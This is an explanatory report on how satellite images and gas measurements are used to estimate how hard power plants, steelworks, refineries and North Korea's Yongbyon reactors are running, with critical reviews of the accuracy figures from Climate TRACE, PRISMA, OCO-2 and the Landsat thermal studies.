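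A white building beside a tower could still be mistaken for a plume. To remove fixed features, the program takes 32 random images of the plant and finds the median value of every pixel. It subtracts this background from the current image and calculates the same statistics again. The subtraction removes most of the signal from a white roof but preserves a plume that comes and goes. It would also partly remove a plume present in most of the 32 images, which may be why the trees also use the statistics from the original image.

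The second type is a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns directly from the pixels. Training starts with networks already trained on other aerial and satellite images, including a set with clouds as one of its categories, and continues with images of power plants. An attention layer assigns a weight to each image patch before the network combines them.

For each image, each type of model produces a score for whether the plant is on and an estimate of its utilization. Determining whether the plant is on is easier, but the utilization estimate is needed to distinguish a plant running at 30% from one at 90%.

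### How accurate one image is

The team tested the models by *cross-validation*. They divided the plants into four groups, trained on two, tuned the settings on a third and tested on the fourth. They kept all images of a plant in the same group, along with any other plants in the same one-degree square of latitude and longitude. The scores below are therefore for plants that were not in the training data.

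| Images | On/off score | Root mean square error in utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Towers, PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 | 0.93–0.96 | 0.20–0.22 |
| Towers, Landsat 8 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.24–0.27 |
| Stacks, PlanetScope and Sentinel-2 | 0.84–0.90 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Stacks, Landsat 8 | 0.81–0.88 | 0.29–0.30 |
| No image: always "on", or the average utilization | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The last row is the baseline for judging the others. Always guessing the average utilization, without using the image, gives a typical error of 0.34. The best tower models reduce that to about 0.21 and explain roughly 60% of the variation in utilization. The stack models explain between about 20% and 40%. A tower plant estimated at 0.6 from one image could easily be running at 0.4 or 0.8.

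Sharper pixels did not help much. Sentinel-2, with 10-meter pixels, did as well as PlanetScope, whose main advantage is its daily images.

The researchers then tested the tower models on 42 plants that had failed the strict selection rules or were in Türkiye, which had no plants in the training set. The utilization errors hardly changed, at 0.22 to 0.27, but the on/off scores fell to between 0.72 and 0.78. Some of these plants have more than one type of cooling system, so part of the plant can run without producing a tower plume. An analyst should therefore check that a plant resembles those in the training set before relying on the on/off score of 0.95.

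### The 30-day average

A second model uses the results from single images to estimate average utilization over the preceding 30 days. It is a linear regression with a penalty that removes inputs of little value. Its inputs include the average estimated utilization and the share of images in which the plant appeared to be on. One set of inputs gives more weight to images with on/off scores far from 0.5, because the first models were more confident about them.

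In addition to the 30 days being estimated, the model uses the past 60 and 180 days for towers and the past 60 and 365 days for stacks, which have fewer usable images. The longer windows steady the estimate when the last month was cloudy, but they also include the plant's earlier behavior, so the model may respond slowly if the plant suddenly changes how it runs. If a window contains no usable images, the program uses the average for the training plants.

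The team trained this model on 2018 to 2022, because PlanetScope took too few images before then, and compared its output with reported generation:

| Plants | Number | Error in 30-day utilization | Error from guessing the average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, cross-validation | 73 | 0.149 | 0.272 | −0.014 |
| Towers, plants outside the training set | 104 | 0.199 | 0.273 | −0.075 |
| Stacks, cross-validation | 97 | 0.196 | 0.270 | +0.012 |
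| Stacks, plants outside the training set | 4 | 0.323 | 0.359 | −0.252 |

The tower models' error fell only from about 0.21 for single images to 0.15 over 30 days, because much of a plant's error repeats from one image to the next. Guessing the average also became more accurate, since monthly utilization varies less than hourly utilization. Relative to that baseline, the tower models improved only slightly, from explaining about 60% of the variation with single images to about 70% over 30 days.

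The second row is a better guide than the first to the accuracy an outsider can expect, because it covers 104 plants that were not in the training set. At those plants, the model explained less than half of the variation, and its estimates were too low by 0.075 on average.

Bełchatów in Poland, Europe's largest power plant, has both towers and scrubbed stacks, so the tower and stack models can be compared at the same site. The tower model was more than twice as accurate. For plants with both, the team averages the two estimates, counting the tower estimate twice.

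### Annual results by region

The researchers averaged the 30-day estimates to get annual utilization for 2019 to 2022. They compared the results with a baseline that was harder to beat, the average utilization of plants with the same fuel in the same country. National statistics provide this average for most of the world without satellite images, so the models are worth using only where they are more accurate than that average.

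| Region | Plants | Error in annual utilization | Error from the national average | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, training set | 78 | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| United States, other plants | 6 | 0.14 | 0.19 | +0.03 |
| Europe, training set | 59 | 0.12 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Europe, other plants | 27 | 0.14 | 0.18 | +0.02 |
| Australia, training set | 7 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Australia, other plants | 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
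| India | 50 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Türkiye | 8 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The results from India are the most encouraging. Indian plants report generation daily rather than hourly, so the models could not be trained on them, yet the error at 50 of these plants was no larger than in the United States. This is good evidence that the relation between plume and output holds in a country absent from the training data.

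The models look less accurate on electricity generation than on utilization. Across all regions, the error in annual generation was 1.75 terawatt-hours (TWh), or about a fifth of what a 2,000 MW plant generates in a year at half load. In India the estimates were too low by an average of 1.38 TWh per plant. Underestimating utilization by 0.03 at every plant would explain that shortfall only if the average plant had a capacity of about 5,250 MW, which is far too large. The models must therefore have underestimated utilization by more at the biggest plants, unless the capacity figures were also too low. For European plants outside the training set, the models estimated utilization better than the national average did, but their error in generation was slightly larger, at 1.39 TWh compared with 1.27 TWh.

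The zero bias in Türkiye is also misleading. The error at eight plants was 0.24, so the bias is zero only because large overestimates and underestimates canceled out.

### Why hard-running plants come out too low

The models performed poorly at high utilization and tended to predict values in the middle of the range. Any model fitted to minimize squared error pulls its predictions toward the middle when its signal is noisy, because the estimate that minimizes that error lies between the value the plume suggests and the average for the training plants.

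The size of the effect follows from the share of the variation that the model explains, written R²:

Average estimate ≈ training average + R² × (true utilization − training average)

The 30-day tower model has a training average of 0.44 and an R² of about 0.7. On average, it would estimate about 0.76 (0.44 + 0.7 × 0.46) for a plant running at 0.9 and about 0.2 for a plant running at 0.1. These estimates still rank the plants in the right order, so the models can separate busy plants from quiet ones, but they would tend to miss sustained operation near full load.

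Australian plants generally run harder than the others in the training set, which included only seven of them. The models underestimated their annual utilization by 0.12. The national average underestimated it by 0.10 and had a slightly smaller error, so the satellite images did not improve on the published statistics for these plants.

The three Turkish stack plants are the most extreme case. They run at about 0.8 of capacity on average, while the stack plants in the training set average about 0.4 in Europe and 0.5 in the United States. The estimates from single images were too low by 0.30 to 0.41, which puts them at about the training average. The models did little better than if they had ignored the images, and some had larger errors than guessing the same value every time would have produced.

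The pull toward the average cannot explain all of this. With an R² of about 0.37, typical of the better stack models, the formula predicts a shortfall of roughly 0.2 for a plant at 0.8. Something else must have made the plumes look small or absent. The scrubbers may not have run continuously, the plant database may have listed the wrong type of scrubber, or the weather may have thinned the plumes. Three plants are too few to tell these explanations apart.

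The satellites pass over in the morning, which may also cause errors in every country outside the training regions. The second model learned how morning activity relates to the monthly average mainly from American and European plants. Where operators follow a different daily pattern, the same morning plume corresponds to a different average. An analyst can't correct this from the images alone, but a typical daily load curve for the country's grid would show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

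### An independent comparison

The team's own tests cover plants where the models apply, but Climate TRACE publishes figures for many more plants, and most of those figures do not come from plumes. *Assessment of the Climate Trace global powerplant CO2 emissions* (Gurney, Aslam and colleagues, 2024) checked the published emissions of US plants against the Vulcan-power database. Gurney's laboratory produces Vulcan, and Gurney owns equity in a company that distributes it, but the database is built from US federal records of chimney measurements and fuel use.

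Climate TRACE had used machine learning for only 65 of the 1,791 plants matched for 2019. For the other 1,726, it had multiplied each plant's capacity by the national average utilization for its fuel, and then by an emission rate.

| | Machine learning | National average |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 65 | 1,726 |
| Average relative difference from Vulcan | −1.1% | −50.0% |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 46.4% | 117.7% |
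| Plants within 20% of Vulcan | 28 (43%) | 151 (9%) |
| Difference in total emissions | −5.8% | −14.0% |

The national average is a poor estimate of a plant's utilization because few plants run close to it. Almost a third of the gas plants run for only a few hours at times of high demand and had a utilization of around 0.02, but Climate TRACE had given them 0.33, about 16 times too high. Among oil-fired plants, 72% ran at around 0.02, and Climate TRACE gave them 0.14. Coal plants were closer to their average, although their utilization ranged from 0.02 to 0.74.

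These examples are all overestimates, which makes the −50% in the table hard to explain. Gurney and colleagues calculate each difference as Climate TRACE minus Vulcan, so a negative average should mean Climate TRACE was too low at a typical plant. But replacing 0.02 with 0.33 raises the estimate. Either another error outweighs this one at many plants, or the sign is inconsistent somewhere in the analysis. The main finding holds either way, since only one plant in eleven came within 20%.

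For the machine-learning plants, the average difference was only −1.1% because overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled. For a single plant, the relevant figure is the standard deviation of 46%, which is consistent with the Climate TRACE team's own results. An error of 0.17 in annual utilization is 38% at a plant averaging 0.45, and the emissions comparison also includes errors in capacity and emission rate.

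The comparison was also a fairly easy test. In the team's annual validation, 78 of the 84 US plants were in the training set, so most of the 65 probably were too. The published estimate for a plant averages all four versions of the model, including versions trained or tuned on that plant's reported generation. Estimates for a foreign plant with no published generation data would not have this advantage.

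Gurney, Aslam and colleagues updated the comparison in *Assessing the accuracy of the Climate Trace global vehicular and power plant* (2026) and found "both improved and degraded convergence" for power plants. They still advise caution in using the figures below the national level.

Climate TRACE (2026) has replied to the same group about a different study, on road traffic in cities. It objected that the researchers had used data from a two-month period affected by a software bug, which it had corrected a year earlier. The reply does not address power plants, but Climate TRACE revises its data every month, so the percentages in the 2024 assessment apply to the version of the power plant data downloaded in December 2023.

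### Current coverage

*Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) describes essentially the same method, in which decision trees and neural networks trained on hourly generation from the United States, Europe and Australia estimate output from plumes. Its list of equipment includes mechanical draft towers, which the 2024 models did not cover. Climate TRACE publishes monthly figures for individual facilities from January 2021 onward, with a delay of about two months.

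About 4% of the world's plants have suitable towers or stacks, but they produce about 43% of the carbon dioxide from power plants that burn fuels other than biomass. The corresponding figures in the 2024 paper were 3% and 32%. The share of emissions is much larger than the share of plants because natural draft towers and wet scrubbers are mostly at large coal plants.

The remaining 96% of plants still receive the average utilization for their country and fuel, and Lancellotti and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are more uncertain. Anyone who uses a Climate TRACE figure for one plant therefore needs to know which method produced it. The dataset lists each plant's utilization. If many plants with the same fuel in the same country share a value, it is almost certainly the national average and not based on observations of the individual plant.

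The same paper gives an average error of 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year across 7,163 power facilities, with estimates ranging from 0 to 35 million tonnes. That error is small for the largest plants but large for a typical one. According to Climate TRACE, electricity generation worldwide emitted about 13.4 billion tonnes in 2024, so those facilities could have averaged at most about 1.9 million tonnes each.

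## Reading furnaces, exhaust gases and traffic at industrial sites

Most industrial sites have no cooling plume that a satellite can use. Steelworks and refineries have furnaces and flares, any plant that burns fuel releases exhaust gas, and sites take in raw materials and ship out products. At best, analysts can use hot surfaces to tell a site's busy periods from its quiet ones, exhaust gas to roughly estimate its activity in megawatts, and stocks to estimate it in tonnes if they also know the deliveries.

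### Why furnaces stand out

The hotter an object is, the shorter the wavelength at which it radiates most. A roof at 27 °C radiates most near 10 micrometers. *Combining Multi-Satellite Products for Monitoring the Steel Industry* (2026) puts the peak for hot industrial sources near 2.2 micrometers at about 1,130 °C and 1.6 micrometers at about 1,530 °C. Sentinel-2 has no thermal sensor, but it records these shortwave infrared wavelengths.

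Very hot surfaces stand out far more at shorter infrared wavelengths. A surface at 1,230 °C emits about 56 times as much radiation as one at 27 °C at 11 micrometers, and nearly 40 million times as much at 2.2 micrometers. Even with reflected sunlight during the day, a single square meter of the hot surface would make a 20-meter Sentinel-2 pixel at the shorter wavelength more than ten times as bright as sunlit ground. The same square meter would warm a 100-meter Landsat thermal pixel by only about 0.4 °C.

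Brick and steel hide most of a furnace's heat. A satellite can detect hot openings, burning gas, and molten metal and slag as workers pour them. These signs show that a furnace is working, but their brightness depends partly on what is exposed when the satellite passes. Flares are an especially poor guide to load, because operators often burn off more gas when a unit starts up or shuts down than when it runs steadily.

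### From hot pixels to tonnes of steel

Climate TRACE's steel estimates come from its member TransitionZero. TransitionZero's *Satellites and steel decarbonisation* (2024) describes a method that uses Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 images to measure the heat inside hand-drawn outlines of 2,301 blast furnaces, coke ovens and other units at 345 steel plants. In its account of the Gary Works plant in Indiana, Climate TRACE explains that a unit's monthly value is the average activity of the pixels inside its outline. The program estimates production from these values, then multiplies it by an emission factor for each type of unit.

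The method covers only plants with blast furnaces, which made 71% of the world's crude steel in 2023. It excludes electric arc furnaces, which mostly melt scrap. TransitionZero acknowledges that the lack of production figures for individual plants makes the estimates hard to test. Lancellotti and colleagues report that peer-reviewed methods cover 99.4% of power emissions in Climate TRACE's data but only 36.9% of manufacturing emissions.

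The 2026 steel paper tried a similar approach at two ArcelorMittal steelworks in Asturias, Spain. The researchers took 1,246 Sentinel-2 images from 2016 to 2024 and calculated three indices for each pixel, including this one:

(L(2.2) − L(1.6)) / (L(2.2) + L(1.6))

L is the radiance at the wavelength in brackets, in micrometers. Sunlight is weaker at 2.2 micrometers than at 1.6, so ordinary ground usually gives a negative value. A hot source raises it. The researchers counted the pixels above a threshold in each year and fitted a straight line through zero relating the count to national steel production. They did the same for blast furnace plants in France and Germany, then used the lines fitted to data from 2016 to 2023 to estimate output in 2024.

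| Country | Error in estimated 2024 steel output, across the three indices |
|---|---|
| Spain | −8.8% to +5.7% |
| France | +0.1% to +14.6% |
| Germany | −15.1% to −12.6% |

A country's steel output usually changes little from one year to the next, so even errors as small as these matter. Spain made 11.4 to 11.9 million tonnes a year in 2023 and 2024, so assuming equal output in both years would have given an error of about 4%. At least two of the three indices had larger errors.

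The paper also reports that in most cases the counts explain more than 90% of the variation in output. Forcing the line through zero inflates this figure, because the usual calculation then measures variation from zero instead of from the average. Two unrelated series that each varied by 10% around their averages would give a figure of about 98%.

A more serious problem is that the production data are national. The researchers assigned Spain's output to the two steelworks in proportion to their capacity, although about 69% of Spanish steel in 2024 came from electric arc furnaces, which are at other sites. The test therefore can't show how accurately the method estimates a single plant's output.

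Large changes at a single unit are better evidence. The coke ovens at Gijón, idle since 2013, showed no hot pixels until they began to restart in 2019. In 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for steel, hot-pixel counts fell by about 50% at a Gijón blast furnace and 30% at the steelmaking furnaces in Avilés. According to press reports, the mills ran at roughly half of capacity in the worst months. Analysts can therefore use hot pixels to tell whether a unit is on and to rank its years by activity, as long as they allow for the number of clear images in each year. To convert the counts to tonnes, they need production figures from the same plant.

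### The Jamnagar refinery

On 7 May 2026, SatVu released a thermal image of the Jamnagar refinery in India, the world's largest, and said in the caption that the refinery was not running at full capacity. The company linked this to the energy crisis that followed the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It did not give the percentage of capacity in use, the date of the image or a comparison with reported throughput.

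India publishes monthly figures for the Jamnagar complex's two refineries, so an outsider can make the comparison. A table from the government's Press Information Bureau gives their combined capacity as 5.605 million tonnes of crude oil in a 30-day month. The throughput figures below come from Hydrocarbon Processing's *Indian refiners' January crude processing slips 0.2% from a month earlier* (2026), Raj's *India crude processing falls 8.9% in April; Middle East supply shifts* (2026) and, for July, OPIS's *India's Fuel Production, Exports Up in July*.

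| Month | Crude processed (million tonnes) | Share of listed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 6.21 | 107% |
| January 2026 | 5.77 | 100% |
| March 2026 | 5.42 | 94% |
| April 2026 | 5.15 | 92% |
| July 2026 | 6.32 | 109% |

HotSat-2 reached orbit on 30 March, so it must have taken the image between then and 7 May. In April the complex ran at 92% of its listed capacity and 84% of its daily rate in July. SatVu's statement is consistent with both numbers, but this is weak support for the method, because someone without the image could have correctly said the same thing. The complex had also run below its listed capacity in March, and in April 2022, long before the crisis, it processed almost exactly as much oil as in April 2026.

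The load when the image was taken may also have differed from the monthly average. If SatVu took the image in early May, the April figure doesn't cover it. The planned maintenance that ThePrint reports at Jamnagar can't explain the image, because that shutdown came in the second half of May.

It is difficult to tell from thermal images how hard a refinery is running, because the boiling points of the products largely determine the temperatures inside a distillation column. The column is about as hot at 70% of its normal flow as at 100%. An image can show that a unit has gone cold, and an analyst who knows each unit's capacity can add up the capacities of those still running to get an upper limit on throughput in tonnes. However, a refinery that slows all its units slightly would look much the same as one at full load.

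### Extra gas times wind speed

Exhaust gas has a more direct connection to load, because a plant that burns more fuel emits more carbon dioxide. Satellites measure the gas from the sunlight it absorbs, and the result is the total amount of gas in the column of air above each patch of ground. The analyst subtracts the amount in clean air nearby and adds up what remains along a line across the plume. Multiplying by the wind speed gives the emission rate:

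Q = U × W × ΔC

U is the wind speed across the line, W is the width of the plume, and ΔC is the average mass of extra gas above each square meter. Suppose the plume is 5 kilometers wide, with 10 grams of extra carbon dioxide above each square meter, and the wind blows at 5 meters per second. Each second, the wind carries a strip of air 5 meters long and 5,000 meters wide across the line. The strip covers 25,000 square meters and contains 250 kilograms of extra carbon dioxide. If the wind and the plant are steady, the plant must be emitting 250 kilograms a second, or 900 tonnes an hour.

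The analyst calculates the load by dividing the plant's hourly emissions by its emissions per unit of electricity. At 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, a typical figure for coal, 900 tonnes an hour implies a load of 1,000 MW. At 1.0 tonne per megawatt-hour, it implies 900 MW. For an efficient gas plant, which emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the same plume would imply 2,250 MW.

The load estimate is proportional to the wind speed, so a 20% error in the wind speed causes a 20% error in the estimate. The satellite doesn't measure wind, so analysts usually take the wind speed from weather models.

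Carbon dioxide is also hard to detect because the air already contains so much of it. The column of air above a square meter of ground holds about 6.6 kilograms, so the 10 extra grams in the example raise the concentration by only 0.15%, or about 0.6 parts per million. A single reading from NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 (OCO-2) is precise to a little better than 1 part per million. Plumes are easier to detect when the plant is large and the wind is light, although a plume's direction becomes uncertain in very light wind.

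When a satellite photographs the whole plume, an analyst can also calculate the emission rate by adding up the extra gas in the plume and dividing by the time the wind takes to carry gas through it. *Two years of satellite-based carbon dioxide emission quantification* (Cusworth, Thorpe and colleagues, 2023) estimates that time from the square root of the plume's area and an adjusted wind speed, and allows for a 50% error in the wind itself.

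### How accurate the gas estimates are

Nassar and colleagues first used OCO-2 to estimate the emissions of individual power plants in *Quantifying CO2 Emissions From Individual Power Plants From Space* (2017). At US plants, their estimates differed from the reported daily emissions by 1 to 17%. They selected cases in which the satellite had crossed a clear plume. Such cases are rare because OCO-2 observes a strip at most 10 kilometers wide and repeats its track every 16 days. *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* counts 20 usable snapshots of 14 plants, seven of them in the United States, between 2014 and 2018.

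A larger sample gave much worse results. *Monitoring and quantifying CO2 emissions of isolated power plants from space* (Lin, van der A and colleagues, 2023) compared estimates from 50 snapshots of 22 US plants, taken by OCO-2 and its successor OCO-3, with hourly emissions reports. The estimates explained only 12% of the variation in reported emissions. Averaging the snapshots for each plant raised this to 40%, but some of the improvement may come only from distinguishing large plants from small ones, which an analyst could do from capacity alone.

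Imaging spectrometers, which record many narrow wavelength bands at each pixel, can trace a plume back to its chimney. In *Quantifying Global Power Plant Carbon Dioxide Emissions With Imaging Spectroscopy* (2021), Cusworth and colleagues examined 17 US coal and gas plants, mostly from aircraft. Their estimates of carbon dioxide emissions differed from simultaneous measurements in the chimneys by 21% on average.

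In a 2023 study, Cusworth and colleagues then tested routine monitoring from orbit at more than 30 coal plants, using OCO-3 and the Italian satellite PRISMA, which has 30-meter pixels. PRISMA provided an average of six usable views of each plant in two years. In the 12 US cases that they could compare with chimney measurements, the average difference was 27% after they left out one case with an error of 69%. Including it raises the average to about 30%. They had also tuned two of the method's settings on the same 12 cases, so errors elsewhere are likely to be larger. For OCO-3, the average difference over 14 cases was 30% with the whole-plume method and 47% with a model of the plume's shape.

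The operator of Matimba, a coal plant in South Africa, reported generating 70,000 to 85,000 megawatt-hours a day between April and July 2021 and 47,000 to 66,000 on later dates. The PRISMA estimates also fell, so the method separated the busy period from the quieter one. But the estimates ranged from only 300 to 1,040 tonnes of carbon dioxide an hour. Dividing the highest estimate by the lowest generation gives about 0.53 tonnes per megawatt-hour, which is too low for any coal plant without carbon capture. Every estimate must therefore have been well below the true emissions, and an analyst who converted the estimates to megawatts would have concluded that the plant was running at a fraction of its actual load.

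A missing plume is weak evidence that a plant is off. The PRISMA satellite detected plumes in 104 of 210 usable scenes. Some of the plants in the other scenes may have been idle, but low sun and dark ground also hide plumes. None of the 12 clear views of Kuwait's Al Zour plant showed a plume. A visible carbon dioxide plume shows that a plant is on, and repeated measurements may show when it was running harder. An estimate of its output in megawatts from one image has an error of about 30% in favorable cases and several times that in bad ones.

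Newer analysis has not removed these problems. In *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data*, Deb and Das (2025) trained a neural network to estimate emissions from maps of gas and wind. Its median error was 14% on simulated images of German power plants but 47% on satellite data from Saudi Arabia. The researchers measured the 47% against daily emissions they had estimated from the Saudi plants' annual totals, not against meter readings.

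Nitrogen dioxide is easier to detect than carbon dioxide because clean air contains so little of it. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses TEMPO, an instrument in geostationary orbit that observes North America hourly during daylight with pixels a few kilometers across. The researchers rotate the images so that the wind always points the same way, average them over two weeks, and apply the formula above to estimate emissions for that period. They calibrated the method on chimney measurements from seven US power plants and applied it to the plant that supplies the Colossus 2 AI data center. Converting nitrogen oxide emissions to megawatts requires knowing the plant's emission controls, which can remove most of these gases without changing the load.

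Europe's planned Copernicus CO2M satellites will measure carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide together, so analysts can use the stronger nitrogen dioxide signal to locate the plume. Each satellite should cover about 50 times as much land as OCO-2 or OCO-3. Under the schedule published in 2024, the first two would launch in 2026 and operate for at least seven years. More coverage will provide more snapshots of each plant but won't remove errors in the wind speed.

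### Stockpiles, tanks and vehicles

A plant's fuel pile can reveal its load over a period through simple bookkeeping:

Fuel burned = deliveries − increase in stock

A 1,000 MW coal plant with an efficiency of 40% burns about 9,000 tonnes of coal a day if the coal contains 24 megajoules per kilogram. If the plant keeps 300,000 tonnes on site and an analyst can measure the pile to within 3%, each measurement can be off by 9,000 tonnes, or one day's consumption. When the analyst measures the pile twice, ten days apart, the two errors combine to about 14% of the coal burned in between. Over 30 days, the combined error falls to about 5%. Deliveries are a bigger problem. A large coal train can carry 10,000 tonnes, so an analyst who misses one delivery over ten days underestimates the plant's consumption by 11%.

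Many oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil, and the tank's wall casts a shadow on the roof. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, the shadow's length equals the roof's depth below the rim. In a tank 60 meters across, each meter of depth holds about 18,000 barrels. An error of one 3-meter pixel in the shadow's length therefore changes the estimated volume of oil by more than 50,000 barrels, or about 15% of the capacity of a tank 20 meters tall.

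An analyst can infer little about a refinery's throughput from its tank levels without also knowing what arrives and leaves by ship and pipeline. S&P Global's *Reliance banks on Jamnagar refinery's flexibility to weather crude shocks* (2026) gives Jamnagar's capacity as 1.4 million barrels a day. At that rate, the refinery processes 18,000 barrels in less than 20 minutes. Its tank levels can stay the same whether it is busy or slow.

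Vehicle counts are even less closely related to load. A refinery or power plant needs nearly as many workers per shift at 60% of capacity as at 100%, and maintenance can fill the car park while the plant is shut. Trucks are more useful where they carry all of a site's product, because the analyst can multiply the number of loads by the weight of each to estimate shipments. But a satellite that passes once a day captures only the trucks present at that moment.

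Lancellotti and colleagues describe road transport models that Climate TRACE checked against average daily traffic from roadside counters in the United States. That comparison tests the models' estimates of road traffic, but not whether traffic at a factory gate follows production. Without reported output from the same site for calibration, vehicle counts can help show whether a site is active or has closed, but they can't support an estimate of its output in megawatts or tonnes.

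## Checking for missed and false signals: North Korea's reactors

North Korea publishes no output figures for the two nuclear reactors at its Yongbyon complex, so outsiders have to check their estimates by comparing one sign of operation with another. A *false positive* is a sign of operation that appears when a reactor is off, and a *false negative* is a sign that is missing when a reactor is running.

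The older reactor can generate about 5 MW of electricity from 25 MW of heat, so analysts call it the 5 MWe reactor. It makes plutonium for weapons. The newer one, an experimental light water reactor, is designed to produce 100 MW of heat and could supply electricity, plutonium or both, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024). 38 North is a publication that analyzes satellite images of North Korea.

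The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has had no inspectors in North Korea since April 2009. Its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) acknowledges that the agency can't confirm whether the reactors are operating unless it has access to the site. Analysts who write that a Yongbyon reactor was "known" to be running are relying on a judgment, usually based on its cooling water.

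### Discharge, ice, steam and warm roofs

North Korea demolished the 5 MWe reactor's cooling tower in 2008 and later changed the cooling system so the reactor could run without one (IAEA, 2022). The reactor now takes water from the Kuryong River and returns it warmer. Analysts look for this discharge, melted ice downstream of the outlet in winter, steam from the turbine hall, and roofs that look warm in thermal images or lose their snow early.

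Discharge alone can be a false positive because the pumps can run while the reactor is off. Arms Control Wonk, a blog on nuclear weapons policy, matched satellite images of water leaving the light water reactor's outlet in 2022 to dates when the IAEA had seen signs of cooling-system tests. Melted ice or steam at the outlet is better evidence of operation because it shows the water is warm. In December 2023 the IAEA (2023) took warm discharge as an indication that the light water reactor had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction. 38 North pointed out that a temporary oil heater could also have warmed the water during a test.

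The absence of a visible sign can also mislead. 38 North's *North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Research Center* (2018) cited the lack of clear steam plumes at the turbine hall as a sign that the 5 MWe reactor might have shut down in March 2018. UN experts later concluded that the reactor had stopped for only a few days in each of February, March and April.

In April 2023 the discharge stopped, and 38 North's *Possible Refueling at Yongbyon's 5 MWe Reactor* (2023) concluded that the reactor had probably shut down, possibly to refuel. According to the IAEA, however, the operating cycle that began in July 2021 lasted until August 2024, when the reactor probably shut down for refueling. The 38 North report was right that the reactor had stopped in April 2023, but the stop was probably too short for refueling.

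### The Landsat study

The largest public test of thermal images at Yongbyon is *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). It used 29 daytime images from Landsat 8 and 9, roughly one for each month from January 2022 to March 2024. Analysts converted the images to surface temperatures and rescaled them to compare different seasons. They then compared the results with assessments by UN experts and the IAEA, and with visible-light images of the discharge.

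| Status of the reactors from other evidence | Strong signal | Weak signal | No distinguishable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or both operating | 8 months | 7 months | At least 2 months |
| 5 MWe reactor interrupted | None | 2 months | 1 month |

The second month without a signal was March 2024, when the image showed nothing significant at the reactors. The analysts do not categorize the remaining seven months in their text. If none of those months had a strong signal, the method clearly detected operation in about a third of operating months. If we exclude them, the share is just under half.

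A high miss rate is unsurprising because the cooling system sends most of the reactor's waste heat to the river, and only the heat that leaks through the building can warm its roof. A 100-meter Landsat pixel also averages the roof with the ground around it. Beyond Parallel considers the sensor's lack of sensitivity the most likely explanation, but notes that the reactor may have been running at low power or that the reported dates of operation may be wrong.

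The river can look warm for other reasons. In the image from 11 January 2022, the 5 MWe reactor had only a weak signal. A stronger one in the river just to the south probably came from sunlit rock and sand exposed by low water. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*, based on other images from that January and February, gives better evidence that the reactor was operating. The river was frozen except for a semicircle of open water around the discharge pipe.

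### How few shutdowns the method has faced

Beyond Parallel found no false positives and concluded that a strong signal probably means a reactor is running. Only images taken while the reactors were off can reveal false positives, and the study has just three that may have been.

The analysts date one of the interruptions to April 2023 in one passage and April 2022 in another, and they also list April 2022 as a month with a strong signal. The interruption was in 2023. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2023) reports that the discharge had stopped by 1 April of that year, had resumed by 12 April and had stopped again by 20 April. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2023) also lists a stop in mid-April 2023. For the previous reporting year, the agency lists short stops only in late September 2021 and late March 2022.

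However, the thermal image is dated 17 April, which matches a Landsat pass in 2022 but not in 2023. Each Landsat satellite returns every 16 days, and *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery* (Ha, Jeong and Koh, 2024) lists passes on 1 April 2022 and 12 April 2023. By that schedule, a satellite passed on 17 April 2022, but the passes in April 2023 fell on the 4th, 12th, 20th and 28th. Unless the date is a misprint, the analysts compared an image from 2022 with a shutdown in 2023.

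A second study, Beyond Parallel's *Yongbyon’s Status during the Trump-Kim Summits*, adds cases from five cloud-free months during a long shutdown of the 5 MWe reactor.

| Thermal image | Other evidence | Was the 5 MWe reactor off? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 April, year uncertain | Stop in mid-April 2023, none reported in April 2022 | Probably not, if the date is right |
| 11 November 2022 | Discharge on 2 November, none in mid-November | Probably |
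| 27 September 2023 | Shutdown of up to 26 days in late September and early October | Almost certainly |
| December 2018; January, February, April and May 2019 | No sign of operation from early December 2018 to July 2021 | Yes |

None of the last seven images showed a strong signal at the reactor. A method with a 35% false-positive rate would still give no false positives in seven independent tests about 5% of the time. These images are weaker evidence than seven independent tests, because five of them come from one shutdown.

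One of the strong months, September 2022, may also be a false positive, because the IAEA saw no discharge late that month. Landsat passed over on 8, 16 and 24 September, so whether the signal was false depends on which image the analysts used.

The method has a worse record at the site's radiochemical laboratory, which separates plutonium from spent fuel. The main outside sign that the laboratory is working is the operation of the steam plant that serves it. Beyond Parallel lists 16 months with strong signals at the laboratory, but IAEA reports show no operation of the steam plant in at least seven of them. Every December, January and February in the study had a weak signal. This pattern suggests the analysts were mostly seeing sunlight on dark roofs in a sheltered valley, a difficulty they acknowledge.

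The same effect may have misled them about 2019. The laboratory appeared to warm between February and May, and they suggested that all operations at Yongbyon were restarting. The IAEA saw no signs of a new reprocessing campaign until February 2021, or of the 5 MWe reactor operating until July 2021.

### Running is not a power level

An analyst can correctly judge that a reactor is on and still be unable to estimate its power. In January 2017 the Kuryong River was mostly frozen, with a plume of open water below the 5 MWe reactor's outlet. Liu and Bermudez, in *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility*, concluded that the reactor was very likely operating, but that they could not estimate its power without measuring the flow of the discharge or how much the reactor had warmed it.

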